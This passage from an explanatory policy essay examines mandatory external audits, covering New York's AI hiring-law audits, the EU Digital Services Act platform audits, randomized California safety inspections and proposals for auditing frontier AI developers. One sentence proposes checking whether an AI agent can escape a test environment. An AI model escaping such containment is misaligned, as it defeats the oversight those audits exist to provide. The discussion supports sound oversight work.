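The city agency in charge of the law waited for complaints, which rejected applicants were unlikely to make because they could seldom tell that software had screened them. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right agency. The agency had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency has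 since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. The change helps applicants in New York only if the employer's human recruiters are fairer than the software, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

### Online platforms in Europe

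Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the report and say how they will respond to the recommendations. Some of the duties that auditors check are simple, such as giving users a way to contact the company. Articles 34 and 35 set much broader duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children. These broader duties matter most to third parties, because an election distorted by a platform can affect people who have never used it.

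*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. Auditors mostly judged compliance with the broad duties from paperwork. They checked that a platform had a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a safeguard, and then usually gave a favourable opinion.

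Many auditors gave no opinion on the duties where regulators already suspected a problem. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counts 14 provisions that EY left out of its audit of Facebook, including the main risk duties. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating and might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a duty for this reason. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The Commission wrote in its rules for these audits that auditors have a special role in assessing compliance "early on", but many auditors have waited for the Commission.

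X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions on the duties under investigation and found that X had failed to assess properly how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to act on FTI's advice, partly because the Commission might reach a different view, and then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. A factory in the reformed Gujarat scheme could not have replaced its auditor, because it had to accept the one it was assigned.

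A new auditor is not always more lenient. The online marketplace AliExpress was the only other platform among the first 19 to change auditors for the second round. Its first auditor, KPMG, had given no opinion on its risk duties. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods worked well enough.

Reported results have improved. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the share of fully positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%. Still, 19 of the 23 services studied received a negative opinion overall. The most common failure was in promptly telling people who reported content what the platform had decided and how they could challenge the decision. On this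 duty, 43% of the reports were negative.

These figures probably overstate the improvement. The percentages exclude every duty on which the auditor gave no opinion, and the second round added four services. After X changed auditors, it received no negative opinion on any individual duty. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

The third round, published in late 2026, had the same gaps. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that, because of open investigations, KPMG gave no view on how well TikTok protects children and Deloitte left seven risks out of its audit of the clothing retailer Shein. FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors.

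### Workplace inspections in California

Neither the New York audits nor the European ones were accompanied by measurements of harm before and after. Apart from the Gujarat experiment, some of the best evidence that outside checks can reduce harm comes from workplace safety.

Safety inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces at random, which let researchers make a fairer comparison. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The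 researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the companies' chances of staying in business.

These were government inspections. The employer did not choose the inspector or pay a fee it could take elsewhere, and the state could punish violations. The experiment therefore supports outside checks backed by a regulator, but it provides little evidence about audits that a company buys from a firm of its choice.

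Workers also have a direct relationship with the company. They can complain or leave, and their employer already pays for many of their injuries through compensation insurance. Even so, inspections led employers to take precautions they had overlooked, and Levine estimates that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. This counts against Dourado's suspicion that companies already take every precaution that is in their own interest. A developer has even less reason to look for ways to protect people it will never have to compensate.

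Workplace injuries are also common enough for researchers to count, but nobody could detect a 9% fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe by watching six developers for a few years. A government that requires AI audits may therefore never learn directly whether the audits prevent the worst harms.

### Objections to compulsory AI audits

Some critics think auditing methods are too immature to write into law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The random scores were one result. In Europe, EY's audit of YouTube gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platform's algorithms, although the recommendations they produce are central to the risks the EU law is supposed to reduce.

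But auditors have also neglected methods that already exist. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors relied on techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These techniques work well for an accounting system that does the same thing every day. The paper proposes testing whether a platform targets advertisements at children by creating accounts that behave like children's and recording which advertisements appear. An auditor can test the system's behavior this way without settling every question about how the algorithm works.

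The objection is therefore strong against a law that requires an auditor to certify that a model is safe. It is much weaker against one that requires an auditor to check only whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether an agent can escape from a particular test environment. Lawmakers could begin with checks like these and require more as methods improve. They would have to keep the requirements easy to revise, since Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards could stop auditors from adapting to new systems.

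The shortage of auditors is a harder objection to answer. If the law requires every developer to hire an auditor and there are too few good ones, some developers will hire bad ones. Local Law 144 attracted auditors, but that did not ensure good audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports.

Frontier AI developers would need far fewer audits than New York's employers, though. If, to use invented figures, ten developers each needed a team of ten for six months a year, the work would take the equivalent of 50 full-time staff, not many more than the 35 or so that METR had. These people would need rare skills, but announcing legal requirements a year or two in advance gives firms time and a reason to train them. Voluntary demand gives firms less reason, since it can disappear when the politics change.

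Before the first European reports came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms could turn ambitious ideas into standard routines. They were largely right. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY often used the text of the law as its standard, along with any definitions Meta had provided. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram users who turned off personalised recommendations did not stay opted out, but EY's report did not mention the problem.

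FTI did exercise judgement under the same law in the same year. For example, it ran readability tests on X's terms of service to decide whether they were as clear as the law requires. Mandatory audits therefore need not be box-ticking exercises, but a company that can choose its auditor can pick one that only ticks boxes. A law could make this harder by requiring auditors to explain how they interpret each duty and forbidding them to skip the difficult ones. If auditors keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, the immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give to independent verification organizations might make them bolder, but it would also reduce the legal consequences of careless work.

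A poor audit can be worse than none if people trust it. When Local Law 144 took effect, some news reports said it made companies prove that their software was free of bias. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. An AI developer whose audit disclosed as little might still persuade customers and legislators that they could stop worrying.

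The best defense of mandatory audits is that compulsory publication lets outsiders discover how poor the audits are. Holznagel, Albert, and Gerchick and colleagues all worked from reports that companies had to publish. The European reports also revealed some of the platforms' internal standards. Facebook, for example, counts a user as "frequently" posting illegal content only at the seventh violation in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours. This defense is weaker for frontier AI, because the public would often see only a summary or a redacted report. Outside critics could still do useful work if developers had to publish what the auditor tested, what it left out and why.

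Large companies can also afford compulsory audits more easily than small ones, and might welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. To address this, the European law exempts smaller platforms and the Illinois law exempts developers with less revenue, but that leaves third parties exposed to whatever the exempt companies build. The California experiment is somewhat reassuring because inspections did not noticeably harm businesses. However, those employers did not have to pay for their inspections, while a small AI developer would have to pay for its audit.

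### Should governments run the tests themselves?

The Digital Services Act allows a rough comparison, because the European Commission both receives platforms' audits and investigates the platforms itself. The Commission had fined three platforms by July 2026, according to *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

| Platform | What its auditors concluded | What the Commission did |
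|---|---|---|
| X | FTI found failures in its risk assessment in the first round; BDO gave no opinion on duties under investigation in the second | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules |
| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | Fined it €200 million in May 2026 |
| AliExpress | KPMG gave no opinion on its risk duties in the first round; FTI found in 2026 that it had not shown its safeguards were effective enough | Fined it €550 million in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce risks |

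The Commission's own tests mattered in the AliExpress case. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reports that these tests showed the site recommending and advertising many illegal products before removing them. Sellers could also get around its product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. Comparing KPMG with the Commission is a little unfair, as KPMG stayed silent because of the Commission's ongoing investigation. But the Commission was willing to test the system and reach a conclusion.

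Enforcement was also slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later, in which time an AI developer can replace a model several times. When Albert wrote in the month of the fine, the Commission had still not decided whether X had met its risk duties, and he expected it to move cautiously because the Trump administration was likely to retaliate.

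Officials are not always better at checking than private firms, either. The New York agency had no commercial reason to please employers, but it missed at least 16 of the 17 possible problems that the Comptroller's staff found. It had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Stein and colleagues studied when governments do the auditing themselves. They divided auditing in each of nine regimes into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For civil aircraft safety, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

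Frontier AI closely fits the conditions under which public bodies did more of the checking, which include possible serious harm to third parties, sensitive information and expensive checks. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, would check the company's management and security and run the tests that need only ordinary access. This would assign government experts to the work with the least private demand, while private firms would do the kind of work they already do in other industries.

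Stein and colleagues estimate, as a first approximation, that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to run AI audits itself. That is many more than a few private audits would take, and a government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them. Even a well-funded institute can test only what developers let it see unless the law gives it a right of access. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has the money to test frontier models but still depends largely on developers' cooperation.

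Mandatory private audits and government tests can also support each other. An auditor that visits every year can learn how a developer makes decisions and tell officials where to look. Officials can then repeat some of the auditor's tests, as the Comptroller's staff did with the New York agency's work, and use their legal powers when a company ignores the results.

Lawmakers may soon have more evidence about Europe's mandatory audits. On 4 December 2026, the Commission asked for comments on how the Digital Services Act is working. It aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, shortly before the Illinois audits begin. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists complaint systems and codes of conduct among the topics, but not the yearly audits.
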